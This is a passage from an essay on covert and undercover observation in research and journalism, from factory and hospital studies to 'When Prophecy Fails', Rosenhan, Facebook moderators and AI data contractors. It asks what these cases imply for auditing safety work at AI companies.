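Thousands of hourly readings from a few lines can make a result look more certain than it is, because a line that does well one hour tends to do well the next. Bernstein therefore reduced the data to one average per line before the curtains and one after. The estimated gain was then 21.2 units an hour, still significant at the 5% level, but with a standard error of 9.6 and a plausible range of roughly 2 to 40. The curtains probably helped, but two lines are too few to establish by how much.

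The production count also doesn't show why the curtains helped. Operators gave roughly equal credit to three things: freedom to adjust the line when problems arose, freedom to try new methods, and fewer interruptions from passing managers and engineers. The curtains changed all three at once. They also seem to have made the crews feel more like teams, and the curtained lines became the loudest on the floor. Bernstein thinks privacy itself mattered more than team spirit, but he bases this on the undercover students and 15 interviews.

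### From covert discovery to a test

The study's strength is the order in which he did things. The hidden observers supplied a hypothesis, that watching these workers made them less productive, and one of them also passed on the idea for the experiment. He then tested the hypothesis with a production count that didn't depend on anything the observers had said. Roulet and colleagues recommend using covert observation this way, as a source of propositions for other methods to refine or test.

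The test was open only in that its data came from the factory's ordinary records. The operators didn't know what the curtains were for, and undercover students again worked among them. The test also left most of the students' stories unchecked. Higher output behind a curtain fits the claim that workers had been hiding better methods, but it can't confirm that a particular man wrote 240 on a whiteboard every hour. The output measure counted units that passed inspection, so it would have missed a device that failed three months later or an injury to a bare fingertip.

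All the evidence comes from one company, which Bernstein considers the study's largest potential limitation. With a single site, he couldn't tell how far the hiding depended on the company's culture or on Chinese manufacturing. He also couldn't take the curtains down to see whether output fell again. The experiment extended into the factory's busiest season, when managers didn't want major changes, and only eight of the 32 crews' lines were due to still be running by the end of December.

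The workers were reasonably well protected. An ethics board had approved the first study, and only Bernstein and the three students could see data that identified anyone. Bernstein removed identifying details before sharing results, even with the company board member who had let him in, which was practical because the wider site had 65,000 workers. Coser's worry about spying for managers still applies, since senior managers later heard what operators had said about their hidden experiments. Roulet and colleagues also call the moral case for the study limited because it mainly helped the company's efficiency, though they add that it might persuade managers to give workers more autonomy.

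### What carries over to AI companies

The factory study alone doesn't show that hidden methods are usually better than official ones, or that auditors of AI companies should leave the staff alone. In hospital research on handwashing, staff did worse when they didn't know they were being observed. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2018) compared known observers with hidden ones, mostly medical students, at a hospital in Taiwan. It matched 3,047 pairs of observations by department, occupation, place and time. Staff cleaned their hands 78% of the time in front of known observers and 55% in front of hidden ones. The gap also varied enough between occupations to mislead anyone comparing them. Known observers recorded 84% for nurses and 68% for physicians, while hidden observers recorded 54% for nurses and 57% for physicians.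 Some of the difference between known and hidden observations could come from who was observing, although both groups of observers had nearly identical training.

Some hospital staff also act as lookouts. In *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs That Used Direct Observation*, a staff member who carried out observations recalled a nurse going into a room to warn colleagues that observers were outside and that they should wash their hands. This is much like the staging in the factory, but here it hides a lapse that could infect a patient.

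The fact that people hide a shortcut doesn't show whether it is dangerous, and the same was true when Dalton's managers evaded rules. At an AI company, a tester who reuses last month's results for a model that has barely changed may avoid a week of pointless work or may miss a new problem. An undercover observer could discover the habit but would need some measure of outcomes to judge it.

Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, studied a task somewhat closer to office work than the factory or the hospitals. He hired 450 American freelancers to categorize images with help from AI recommendations. They changed an answer to match the AI 26.2% of the time when an evaluator could see how often they did so, and 30.5% of the time when the evaluator couldn't. Being observed also lowered their accuracy from 79.1% to 76.4%, even though they knew the evaluator had been told to judge them on expected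 accuracy alone. This was a half-hour task for strangers, but it suggests that people rely less on a useful aid when they think it will make them look bad. Engineers who let a model write or grade safety tests might have the same reason to play down its role in front of an auditor.

Outside auditors of AI companies seldom arrive unannounced. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. The paper describes four levels of assurance. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and neither of the top two is feasible yet. An auditor at the phone factory would have faced a further difficulty. Staff had misled their own senior managers about how the lines worked, so the auditor could have established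 that the managers were honest and still been wrong about the lines.

Bernstein's warning would be easier to apply to AI companies than his method. He studied 16 lines that made nearly the same product, with each crew turning out about 2,400 units a shift. No AI company has 16 teams releasing the same model, and it is unclear what a safety team would count in place of defect-free units. The number of completed tests, for example, could rise because the tests had become shallower. A student could learn a station on the line in a morning, but someone would need months on a testing team to recognize which omissions mattered. Three recruits would also stand out in a team of ten, though they could go unnoticed in a factory of that size.

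Still, the second step might not need a curtain or an undercover observer. In *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026) used sanitizer dispensers that logged every use in a German intensive care unit. An observer the staff knew about recorded 70% compliance, but the researchers estimated from the logs that the everyday rate was about 53%. (They report an average of 3.9 uses per patient per hour with the observer present and 2.6 without, which implies a larger drop and a rate nearer 47%.) Use fell back to its usual level as soon as the observer left. Systems for testing AI models can keep similar logs. If an insider said that colleagues tested more thoroughly when auditors were due, someone with access to those logs could compare audit weeks with ordinary ones across several releases.

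The phone company let Bernstein see its production data and hung the curtains for him. A researcher who had entered an AI company without permission could expect neither kind of help. An insider might come up with the hypothesis alone, but testing it would probably require an auditor or regulator with the right to see the records.

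## When Prophecy Fails and covert observers who changed what they observed

Bernstein's students were three people in a factory of 14,000, but in the best-known covert study in psychology, researchers made up a third of the people at one crucial meeting, and the group came to treat one of them as a spiritual guide. *When Prophecy Fails*, the book about the study, helped launch the theory of cognitive dissonance, but for decades nobody outside the team could compare it with the field notes.

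### The flood that didn't come

Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. In 1954 she wrote down messages saying that a flood would devastate North America on December 21 and that flying saucers would collect the believers beforehand. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University's health center, and his wife Lillian. The couple ran a discussion group on UFOs and the occult in East Lansing, Michigan.

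The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter already had a theory about movements whose prophecies fail. They explain in *When Prophecy Fails* (Festinger, Riecken and Schachter, 1956) that they had relied mainly on historical records until they came across Martin's group by chance. They expected that believers who had given up a lot for the prophecy, and who had other believers around them, would keep their faith after the prophecy failed and try harder to convert others. Someone who has lost a job over a belief finds it painful to admit that the belief was false. Festinger called this kind of discomfort cognitive dissonance. New converts make it easier to go on believing. The flood was predicted for a specific date, so the researchers could state their own prediction in advance and watch the group before and after that date.

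The researchers joined by pretending to believe, and hired several observers who did the same. One observer, Elizabeth Williams, told the Laugheads that she had dreamed of a luminous man who rescued her from a flood. She played up the flood when she saw how much it impressed people. In East Lansing, 33 people came to meetings, but the researchers counted only eight as heavily committed. Skeptic Ink's *Skeptics' Bookshelf* (2014) mentions one crucial meeting with five researchers and ten real members.

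In the early hours of December 21, after the saucers had repeatedly failed to arrive, Martin announced a new message saying that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members who had been turning reporters away now contacted the press and promised to sing carols on Christmas Eve while they waited for the aliens again. *When Prophecy Fails* presents this as the surge in recruiting that the researchers had predicted.

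The book influenced psychologists, as well as scholars of early Christianity who wondered how a movement could grow after its leader was executed. In 2017 Roulet and colleagues still cited the study as an example of what covert observation had contributed to social science. They also argued that covert work lowers the risk of disturbing people's natural behavior.

Some readers had doubts long before anyone opened the notes. A writer for *Discover* pointed out that the group broke up a few weeks after the prophecy failed, and saw little evidence that most members kept believing for more than a few days. Later researchers struggled to find the effect elsewhere. Thompson and Oskamp (1974) called their study, *Difficulties in Replicating the Proselyting Effect in Doomsday Groups*, an abortive test, partly because they found it hard to demonstrate any change in recruiting. In *When the Bombs Drop*,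 Balch, Farnsworth and Wilkins observed a Baha'i sect whose leader had predicted nuclear war for April 29, 1980. The sect lost members and enthusiasm when the war didn't come.

Other readers trusted the authors because they admitted influencing the group somewhat. In *The Case of the Invisible Experimenter(s)*, the psychologist Douglas Medin retells an incident from the book in which Martin more or less ordered one of the researchers to lead a meeting. The researcher suggested that everyone meditate in silence, and during the silence a member acted as a medium for the first time. Medin thought the observers' overall effect was probably minor and praised the authors' discussion of it as a model of good science. He was writing before the notes became available, so he relied almost entirely on the authors' account.

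### What the field notes show

In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (*Journal of the History of the Behavioral Sciences*, 2025), independent scholar Thomas Kelly compared the book with Box 4 of Festinger's papers at the University of Michigan's Bentley Historical Library. The box, which opened to researchers only recently, holds research notes, telephone logs, transcripts and the team's internal messages. Kelly also read UFO magazines from the 1950s and copies of Martin's messages in another archive.

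The notes suggest that Riecken had much more influence than the book describes. In November, one observer wrote that the group sat in mounting tension until Riecken arrived, and that Martin then greeted him as Brother Henry and asked whether he had a message for them. In early December, Riecken wrote that he could have taken over the movement if he had brought any message. He told one member that he belonged to two mystical brotherhoods. In another document, Martin calls him the favorite son of "the Most God". Kelly found that document's handwriting hard to read and used ChatGPT to transcribe it, so its exact wording is less certain than the rest of the evidence.

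Riecken's status mattered most on the night the prophecy failed. Martin first tried to explain the failure with a message, which Riecken mocked in front of the others before walking out. Charles Laughead followed him. Outside, Riecken said he was losing his faith and asked for help, and Laughead gave a long speech, saying he had cut every tie and could not let himself doubt. Riecken took the speech as confirmation of the theory. He went back in, looking ecstatic according to Festinger's notes, and announced that his doubts had gone. Martin brightened and wrote the message that God had called off the flood.

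So two of the book's main pieces of evidence, Laughead's declaration of faith and Martin's new message, came straight after something Riecken did. Kelly concludes that Riecken drove both. This is very plausible for the speech, since Riecken had asked for it, but less certain for the message, because Martin had already produced one explanation before Riecken walked out and might well have produced another without him. Still, nobody can use that night to learn what the group would have done if left alone.

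Williams went further, holding sessions of automatic writing for a member she disliked and pretending to channel extraterrestrials. Martin heard how Williams and another observer had mysteriously joined the movement, and took their arrival as independent confirmation of her beliefs. Williams was also caring for the Laugheads' children when a university psychologist came to check on them at a relative's request. Williams revealed that she was a researcher and told the psychologist to stop and check with her boss, and university officials had the inquiry dropped. Because this was a possible case of child neglect, interfering with it was worse than deceiving adults about a study. The team was also influencing what happened to a family whose commitment it was supposed to be recording.

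Kelly found several places where the book conflicts with other records.

| *When Prophecy Fails* | Other records |
| --- | --- |
| None of the more than fifty recipients published Laughead's August 1954 letter about the flood | The magazine *Roundhouse* printed it in September |
| The group made one brief effort to win followers in late summer and then did little until the prophecy failed | The August letter announced a forthcoming book of Martin's teachings, and by the researchers' own notes she clashed with the police over her work with high school students |
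| A believer called Mark kept a sealed box and wouldn't break the seal even to get his own papers out | Riecken sealed the box himself and gave it to one of the observers |
| Martin's faith stayed "firm, unshaken and lasting" | In 1955 she told the editor of a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to collect her physically |

*When Prophecy Fails* is wrong about the letter, but its account of the box is a more serious problem. Unless the box later changed hands, the book describes one of the study's own observers as a believer and uses his behavior as evidence of lasting belief. Festinger also contradicted the book a year later in *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance*, which describes the group as 25 to 30 people who believed completely, although *When Prophecy Fails* had reported doubters and deserters.

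Some of the evidence about recruiting is weaker. Several of the most striking notes date from December 18 and 19, after the saucers had failed to arrive when first predicted, so *When Prophecy Fails* could fairly call this recruiting after a disappointment. Kelly replies that the book shifts the moment of failure to suit its theory, and gives a good example. In early December a cemetery plot salesman came to the house, and Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to him. On December 18 she lectured an Air Force sergeant for an hour and a half. *When Prophecy Fails* treats the first visit as part of a quiet period and the second as a sign of how much energy the group was now putting into winning converts.

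### Replies to Kelly

In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas agreed that the infiltration raised ethical problems but found Kelly's focus on recruiting a bit narrow. He thought Kelly should have said more about how Martin's and the Laugheads' commitment to UFOs deepened after the failure. Kelly answers that the book's theory concerned one prophecy, not UFOs in general. That seems right, but it doesn't settle whether Martin recanted. Her remark to the magazine editor could be an admission of error or an attempt to rescue the prophecy by making it less literal, which is roughly what the theory would predict. Kelly also found that 24 later volumes of Martin's teachings never defend or describe the prediction, so she evidently stopped promoting it, though people can stop talking about a belief for many reasons.

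Kelly overstates some of what the notes show. His abstract says Riecken admitted that he "precipitated" the study's climactic events, but Riecken used that word in his note to describe a scene in the house after he walked out. Kelly also writes that Riecken invented psychic messages to shape that night. The notes he quotes from that night show Riecken pretending to doubt and then pretending to believe, which was manipulative, but they don't show him inventing a message. A commenter in *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, an online forum discussion, saw good evidence that the authors interfered more than they admitted but little evidence that they knew their central claims were false, though the commenter hadn't read the book or the archive. The distinction is sound, but the story of the box is hard to explain as an honest mistake.

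Psychologists have also defended the theory itself. In *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones answered a *New Yorker* article that had drawn on the controversy. They wrote that thousands of experiments have tested dissonance since 1956, and that the theory never implied that belief always grows stronger after a failed prediction or stays that way forever. In one experiment, Christians read an article denying that Jesus was the son of God, and those who accepted it as genuine came to believe more strongly in his divinity. Such evidence may well be enough to support the theory, but it can't show what happened in Martin's house. A covert study of a company would usually aim to establish what happened inside that particular company.

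### Rosenhan's pseudopatients

Another famous covert study went unchecked for decades. In 1973 the Stanford psychologist David Rosenhan published "On Being Sane in Insane Places" in *Science*. He reported that he and seven other healthy people had got themselves admitted to psychiatric hospitals. According to The Hospitalist, their only reported symptom was hearing voices that said "empty, hollow, thud," but the hospitals kept them for an average of 19 days. KALW reports that the volunteers included a graduate student, three psychologists and two doctors, and that they entered 12 wards. Rosenhan concluded that psychiatrists couldn't reliably tell the sane from the insane.

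Most psychology textbooks were quoting Rosenhan's study by the 1980s, according to *On the troubling trail of psychiatry's pseudopatients stunt*, a review in *Nature*. *The Great Pretender*, in the New York Journal of Books, links the study to the overhaul of the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, which switched to defining illnesses by lists of symptoms. Psychiatrists wrote to *Science* to complain about the method, but they couldn't check what had happened without knowing which hospitals and patients Rosenhan meant.

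The journalist Susannah Cahalan investigated Rosenhan's study for her 2019 book *The Great Pretender*. According to Undark (2019), she obtained his files, including the manuscript of a book about the study that he never finished. His publisher had sued him to recover its advance. She could find only two of the volunteers, and their accounts differed meaningfully from what Rosenhan had published.

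Rosenhan's own hospital record differed too. According to Pulse Uganda's *Her Illness Was Misdiagnosed as Madness*, the psychiatrist wrote in the admission note that Rosenhan had had symptoms for months, could hear what other people were thinking, put copper pots over his ears to keep the voices out, and felt suicidal. A doctor is unlikely to have invented the copper pots, though a defender of Rosenhan could argue that the psychiatrist exaggerated, since the study was about psychiatrists seeing illness that wasn't there. If the note is accurate, the hospital acted reasonably in admitting a man who said he was suicidal.

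Cahalan concluded that Rosenhan had distorted the facts on purpose. Her evidence is strongest where she had a record he didn't write, such as the admission note. It is weaker for the volunteers she couldn't trace, because failing to find people after more than forty years doesn't prove they never existed.

### How a covert study can be made easier to trust

Both studies had problems beyond the honesty of the people who ran them. A careful covert researcher would face the same problems, but can do something about each.

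Observers who take part in a group change what happens in it. Martin's followers didn't know they were being studied, but they reacted to observers who arrived as new believers with dreams of a flood. In a group that small, Riecken could hardly be neutral, since even suggesting that they sit in silence had consequences. Fewer observers would have helped, as would a cover story that didn't confirm what the group already believed. Observers can also agree beforehand what to do if asked to lead, log their own actions, and report whether the conclusion holds without the events they influenced. This last test would have removed Laughead's speech and Martin's new message from the evidence. A hidden researcher on an AI company's testing team would have to say whether a model looked ready for release, because that would be their job. They could at least write down their advice before the decision,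 so that readers would know which decisions it might have influenced.

Secrecy also makes it hard to ask questions and take notes. The abstract of Riecken's *Unidentified Interviewer* describes the difficulty of collecting the data the theory required, before and after the crucial date, while passing as ordinary believers. Ordinary believers don't go around interviewing everyone about their faith. As the study ended, Riecken got round this by announcing that he was the "earthly verifier", whose task was to compare members' accounts with what the space beings already knew. He got his interviews, but he probably also strengthened the beliefs he was trying to measure. Note-taking suffered as well. The observers sat through all-night meetings and wrote them up afterwards, and Festinger recalled that the researchers took prescription drugs to stay alert. (Rosenhan's volunteers had it easier, since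 hospital staff reportedly charted their note-taking as "writing behavior".)

A second observer helps with missing or unreliable notes. Riecken knew what he had said to Laughead outside, but Festinger, who was in the house, recorded how Martin reacted when Riecken returned. Observers should write their notes separately before they talk, or they may end up with one shared version. Researchers can also reveal themselves at the end and ask their questions openly, as Bernstein's students did.

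The third problem is that field notes usually stay private. The most damaging evidence against Festinger's team came from what its own members wrote in 1954, which was franker than their book. Researchers could deposit notes with a library before publishing and set a date for their release. That might make them write less frankly, and notes that name people are dangerous to keep, because a court can demand them. Redaction reduces the danger to the people named. Kelly posted redacted copies of his archival sources in a public repository, so other historians can check his reading. But even a ten-year delay before release is a long wait for anyone who wants to know whether an AI company is cutting its safety tests now. An independent reader who compared the notes with the draft, in confidence, before publication would serve that purpose better, and could have caught the story of the box in 1956.

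Finally, disguised names make it harder to study the same people or place again. Festinger and his colleagues gave Martin and her followers pseudonyms, but newspapers had already printed the leaders' real names. Kelly thinks someone could have discredited the published account decades ago by sending a postcard to Martin or the Laugheads, so in their case scholars' lack of curiosity was a bigger obstacle than the pseudonyms. The pseudonyms hid the other members better. Most of their real names are still unknown, and Kelly can offer only indirect evidence that they stopped believing. A researcher could leave a sealed list of real names and sites with a university or archive, which could later ask the people on it whether they would speak to someone else. The list would need strong protection, for the same reasons that Humphreys's did. It would also have to be made at the start of the study,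 because by the time Cahalan went looking, she could find only two people to ask.

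## An undercover reporter among Facebook's content moderators

Decades passed before anyone could compare Festinger's and Rosenhan's accounts with other records. In 2018 a British television reporter secretly filmed Facebook's content moderators, the outsourced workers who review posts that users have reported and decide which ones can stay up. Facebook answered the allegations point by point before the program aired. Facebook was a social network rather than an AI company, but similar outsourced workers now rate and filter what chatbots write.

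### Getting hired

The production company Firecrest Films sent the reporter to work for Cpl Resources, a Dublin contractor that ran Facebook's largest center for moderating British content (Channel 4, *Dispatches investigation reveals how Facebook moderates content*). He spent six weeks there in March and April 2018 (The Irish Times, *Facebook’s Dublin moderators criticised for not removing abusive videos*). He filmed training sessions and office conversations, and moderated reports himself.

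Facebook's backlog of reports made it easier for the reporter to get in, because a contractor that has to fill many jobs at short notice can't vet each applicant very closely. Facebook aimed to assess every report within 24 hours, but at one point 15,000 were waiting, some for as long as five days. In an interview for the program that Facebook (2018) published in full, Richard Allan, a Facebook vice president, said Cpl had hired the reporter in a recruitment drive meant to clear the backlog. Facebook's head of public policy in Ireland later told a parliamentary committee that outsourcing let the company add staff quickly (Oireachtas, 2018).

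A new moderator also has a good excuse for asking questions. Trainers expected the reporter to ask what the rules were and why, whereas Dalton had to explain why an assistant was curious about matters above his job.

### What the trainers taught

Moderators could ignore a violent post, delete it, or mark it as disturbing, which restricted who could see it. Trainers used a video of a man punching and stamping on a toddler as an example of what to mark as disturbing and leave up, unless the caption celebrated the violence. A campaigner had reported the video in 2012 and been told that it broke no rules.

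Remarks made in training are better evidence than remarks made over lunch, because a trainer who gets a rule wrong passes the mistake on to the whole class. Facebook (2018) wrote in its letter to the producers that Cpl had 14 trainers for 650 staff. The reporter heard only some of those trainers, but Facebook retrained all of them and revised its training materials worldwide.

Facebook had published its moderators' detailed guidelines for the first time that April, so viewers could compare what they saw with the official rules.

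| What the reporter found | Facebook's stated rule | Facebook's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trainers used the toddler video as an example of what to leave up | Remove non-sexual child abuse unless sharing it might help rescue a child | Conceded the mistake and put the exception under review |
| A video of two schoolgirls fighting stayed up with a warning | Leave up bullying videos shared to condemn it, unless the child or a parent objects | Defended the rule, but deleted the video after learning that the mother objected |
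| Trainers approved a cartoon of a girl being drowned, with a racist caption | Remove hate speech | Conceded the mistake and deleted the cartoon |
| A moderator left up abuse telling "Muslim immigrants" to leave | Remove attacks on religious groups, but allow opinions about immigration | Called such statements borderline and defended allowing them |
| A trainer said to ignore signs that a user was under 13 | Ban under-13s, but check ages only when someone reports them | Defended the practice, then changed it |
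| Thousands of reports waited more than a day | Assess reports within 24 hours | Conceded the delay, but denied that it affected suicide reports |
| Cpl staff couldn't delete posts on some popular pages | Apply the same rules to everyone | Confirmed the extra review, but denied that it protected anyone |

In several of these cases the moderators were following Facebook's rules, so the objection is to the rules. The fight video stayed up because the person who posted it had condemned the violence, and anyone could have criticized that rule after reading the published guidelines. But with the errors about the toddler and the cartoon, someone reading the guidelines would have thought Cpl was teaching the opposite of what it actually taught.

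The trainer told the class to "pretend that we are blind" when a user seemed to be underage, unless the user admitted it. In its letter, Facebook promised to investigate why anyone at Cpl would have suggested ignoring underage users, but also said that Cpl had been right to take no action in the case described, because nobody had reported the user's age. A week later, Bickert (2018) announced in *Working to Keep Facebook Safe* that moderators would start to suspend any account that looked clearly underage, whatever the original complaint was about.

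### Where Facebook's answers fell short

Facebook gave two accounts of the toddler video that are hard to reconcile. In the letter of July 10, the company said it had removed the video once it knew the child was safe, and had used software to block new copies ever since. On August 1 it told the Irish committee that the child had been identified in 2012, that the video should have been removed then, and that Facebook took it down when the journalists raised it. The letter makes sense only if Facebook learned in July 2018 that the child was safe. Even then, the interviewer told Allan that the video was still online, and Allan supposed that somebody had shared it again.

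The exception was defensible. Facebook cited Malaysian news reports that a neighbor had recognized the child after seeing the video on Facebook. But Facebook was wrong to leave the video up for years after it had served that purpose.

The dispute over suicide reports is harder to judge. A Cpl worker told the reporter that the backlog could include them. Facebook replied that they went into a separate queue, and that staff had reviewed almost 100% of high-priority reports on time during the two months of filming. The worker may not have known about a queue handled by other people. But Facebook published no records that outsiders could use to check its figure, and a separate queue helps only if a person or software recognizes that a report is about suicide.

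The special treatment of popular pages shows how little a contractor's staff could see. The reporter learned that five violations should normally be enough to remove a page, but posts on certain pages went to Facebook's own staff through a process called shielded review. These included the pages of Tommy Robinson, a far-right activist with more than 900,000 followers, and the far-right group Britain First. Facebook renamed the process "Cross Check" in May 2018, between the filming and the broadcast. It said the second review only prevented mistakes, and pointed out that it had removed Britain First in March.

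A moderator at Cpl could say that a post had gone to Facebook, but not what happened to it there. In 2021, the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen provided better evidence by leaking internal documents, which showed that Cross Check had let some prominent users escape the normal penalties.

The reporter's colleagues also had a theory about why Facebook tolerated bad content. One said that too much censorship would make people lose interest, and that "it's all about making money at the end of the day." Allan answered that he attended the senior meetings where Facebook made these decisions, and that they weren't about money. The interviewer objected that moderators were on the front line and Allan wasn't. Their front-line work is a good reason to believe the moderators about moderation, but not about meetings they never attended. Allan was in a position to know Facebook's motive but had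 a strong reason to deny that it was money, so neither account settles the question.

### Reporters and researchers

Nobody disputed that the trainers had said what the reporter recorded, so the argument was about what their words meant and how typical they were. Recordings have a large advantage here over field notes typed up after a shift. Naming the company also helped, because Facebook could look up particular posts and either admit or contest each mistake. Bernstein disguised the factory he studied, so it could not have responded publicly in this way.

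The program had no systematic sample of moderators' decisions. Allan complained that the journalists had picked out the bad examples, and hoped the reporter had also seen people doing good work. The interviewer suggested that the number of mistakes worldwide "must be huge", but neither of them gave an error rate. To estimate one, a researcher might have recorded every decision on certain shifts and had an expert check a random selection against the rules. Journalists don't usually need such an estimate, since their job is to establish that something serious happened and that the public should know. They also answer to editors and lawyers, and an employer may sue, as the supermarket chain Food Lion sued ABC over reporters who had taken jobs there under false pretenses.

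The people on camera probably suffered most directly. The Journal's *'The time for apologies is over'* (2018) reports that Cpl urged them to take time off for their wellbeing. Facebook also promised that anyone at Cpl who behaved inconsistently with its values would stop reviewing content. Although the trainers were responsible for their remarks, they hadn't set Facebook's moderation budget, which Allan admitted was too small. Allan also admitted that some of the training slides were old and wrong.

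### Workers who investigate their own workplaces

In the Data Workers' Inquiry, by contrast, moderators and other workers decide what to investigate. The project engaged 25 workers from ten countries between 2023 and 2025, according to *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers’ Epistemic Authority in AI Research* by Miceli, Dinika and colleagues. The workers produced 21 works, including reports, podcasts, comics and films. Some had moderated social media, while others had labeled examples used to train AI systems or posed as chatbots. The organizers came from the Distributed AI Research Institute and two institutions in Berlin.

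Each worker spent 50 to 70 hours on the project over two or three months and earned €35 an hour, about as much as a junior academic researcher in Germany. They learned research methods, chose their own questions and interviewed or surveyed colleagues, with advice from an organizer. Local lawyers checked every work before publication.

Most contributors used their own names, but they chose to hide different things. Three moderators at Telus Digital in Germany named their employer and its client, Meta (Facebook's parent company), despite strict confidentiality agreements. They used pseudonyms, distorted their voices, and recorded their podcast in German so that nobody would recognize their accents in English. Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, a Venezuelan living in Colombia, published under her own name but left out the platforms she worked for. Botlhokwa Ranta named herself and the contractor Sama in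 a study of migrant women who moderated content in Kenya. Revisiting stories of sexual violence distressed her so much that the organizers brought in a trauma therapist.

The findings are mostly about working conditions: unpaid time, insecure contracts, psychological harm and the exploitation of migrants. Milagros Miceli, the project's leader, told Dachwitz in the interview *The hidden workers behind AI tell their stories* that some workers had avoided seeing a psychologist or a lawyer because they were told it would break their confidentiality agreements.

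A few of the works listed by the Data Workers' Inquiry bear more directly on the quality of AI systems. One film is about how poorly data workers in Syria were trained, and a study of TikTok moderators describes relentless performance targets. If people label examples badly or in a hurry, a filter trained on those examples may make more errors. The workers can report poor training and time pressure, but someone would have to test the filter to find out whether these had made it less accurate.

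The organizers are open about the project's strong selection effects. They recruited only people who already belonged to unions, works councils or similar groups, partly because such people are better prepared for the risks. The project also aims to help workers organize, so a contented moderator would have had little reason to join. One participant favored free-market policies, which made the organizers ask whether they were assuming too much about workers' politics. The works are good evidence that certain abuses happened at certain companies, but they can't show how many data workers experience them.

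Miceli and her colleagues record no replies from Telus, Sama or Meta, so readers can't tell which claims the companies admit and which they contest, as they can with the Dublin footage. Asking for replies before publication would have let the companies correct mistakes, but it would also have warned employers that some of their staff were talking.

### Inside the AI data contractors

A reporter who wanted to repeat the Dublin investigation at an AI data contractor might hardly need to hide being a journalist. Nieman Lab found contractors advertising for journalists to work as fact-checkers and "AI trainers", and Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes a freelance reporter in India who took such work to pay her bills.

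Hiring can also be very fast. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (roughly, "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a Chinese article by 科技迷M (2026), follows a writer with the pseudonym Katya. An AI program interviewed her for Mercor, which says about 30,000 professionals work through it each week. Her first project stopped two days after she started. For her next one, the briefing came 45 minutes after she signed the contract. Managers have neither the time nor much reason to get to know a newcomer when projects open and close this quickly.

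But Katya never learned whose AI she was training or what the project was for. Her managers referred only to "the client", whereas everyone at Cpl at least knew the client was Facebook. Contracting companies may also watch their workers closely. Mercor required Katya to install monitoring software, and *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (Ciraolo, 2026) covers a report accusing the platform Outlier of tracking its workers and passing on their data without consent.

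In 2025 and 2026, several of the most revealing accounts of such work came from leaks rather than undercover reporting. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, used instruction guides, workplace messages and real user prompts to show that hundreds of contractors were reading people's ChatGPT conversations and rating the chatbot's answers. Internal documents showed that the contractors were training it to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human. They were instructed to pass on tasks that raised "potential safety concerns". OpenAI said it first filtered personal information out of the conversations, but acknowledged that sensitive details could get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also used human reviewers. To protect sources, Cox quoted none of the users' prompts, so readers have to trust his description of them.

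Leaked instructions, like published ones, can differ from what workers do. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that several of OpenAI's contractors had lost their jobs for letting AI do the work. Someone who had read only the guides would have assumed that people wrote the ratings. Instructions also go out of date. Futurism described a set that the magazine *Inc.* obtained from Surge AI, a company whose contractors help to train models such as Anthropic's Claude. The set, which covered medical advice, hate speech and violence, leaked in 2025, but Surge had last updated it in July 2024.

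An undercover rater could learn much that these documents leave out, such as how long people spend on each answer and whether anyone responds when they report a dangerous one. They would be unlikely to learn what the AI company does with the reports. Allan told the interviewer that Cpl's moderators similarly saw only "part of the total system". Researchers and executives at the AI company decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and they have no need to explain themselves to a contractor's temporary staff. Joining those researchers would take specialist skills and several interviews, and the lab would probably discover that the applicant was a journalist.

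Documents sometimes get out of the core companies anyway. In 2025 Reuters obtained Meta's internal standards for its chatbots, more than 200 pages on what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable. The standards allowed "sensual" chats with children. The programmer Willison (2025) called the contents grim, but said such documents are among the best available descriptions of how these systems are meant to behave. A contractor applying the standards could have reported what they permitted, but probably not who at Meta argued for them or whether anyone objected.

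## Ethnographers inside AI laboratories and technology companies

Unlike a contractor who rates chatbot answers, an ethnographer working in an AI laboratory with its permission can attend some of the meetings where staff argue about what to build, and can openly ask about them afterwards. Anthropologists were already doing this in the 1980s. But when a researcher works openly, the people being studied, or their employer, often gain some control over what the researcher sees and publishes.

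### Forsythe among the knowledge engineers

The anthropologist Diana Forsythe spent years in several academic laboratories that built expert systems, programs that answered questions in a field such as medicine by applying rules taken from a human specialist. Knowledge engineers, usually graduate students, sat down with a specialist and slowly turned that person's reasoning into simple rules. Many of the systems performed well technically, but their intended users resisted them.

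*Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, Roy's student essay for a course on the history of computing, lists seven points on which Forsythe thought the engineers and social scientists disagreed.

| | Knowledge engineers | Social scientists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What knowledge is | Easy to define | Very hard to define |
| Who has it | Experts have it and novices lack it | It depends on the situation and the culture |
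| How people reason | By formal rules | In ways that vary with their society and culture |
| Where knowledge is found | In the expert's mind | Partly in how people organize their work and lives |
| Tacit knowledge, which people use without putting it into words | They mostly ignored it | They consider it crucial |
| How to study it | Interview the expert | Watch the work and compare it with what people say |
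| How far it applies | Everywhere | Often only locally |

The engineers relied on interviews, usually with only one specialist, whose answers they treated as representing the whole field. They also mistook the specialist's description of the work for the work itself. Jerolmack and Khan later warned sociologists against a similar mistake, but in these laboratories it ended up in software. Specialists don't mention steps they have stopped noticing, so the engineers never wrote rules for them. The engineers knew that their systems could fail suddenly on questions slightly outside their rules. They called this falling off the "knowledge cliff" and considered it a purely technical problem. Forsythe thought the missing rules were partly to blame, along with the engineers' unexamined assumptions.

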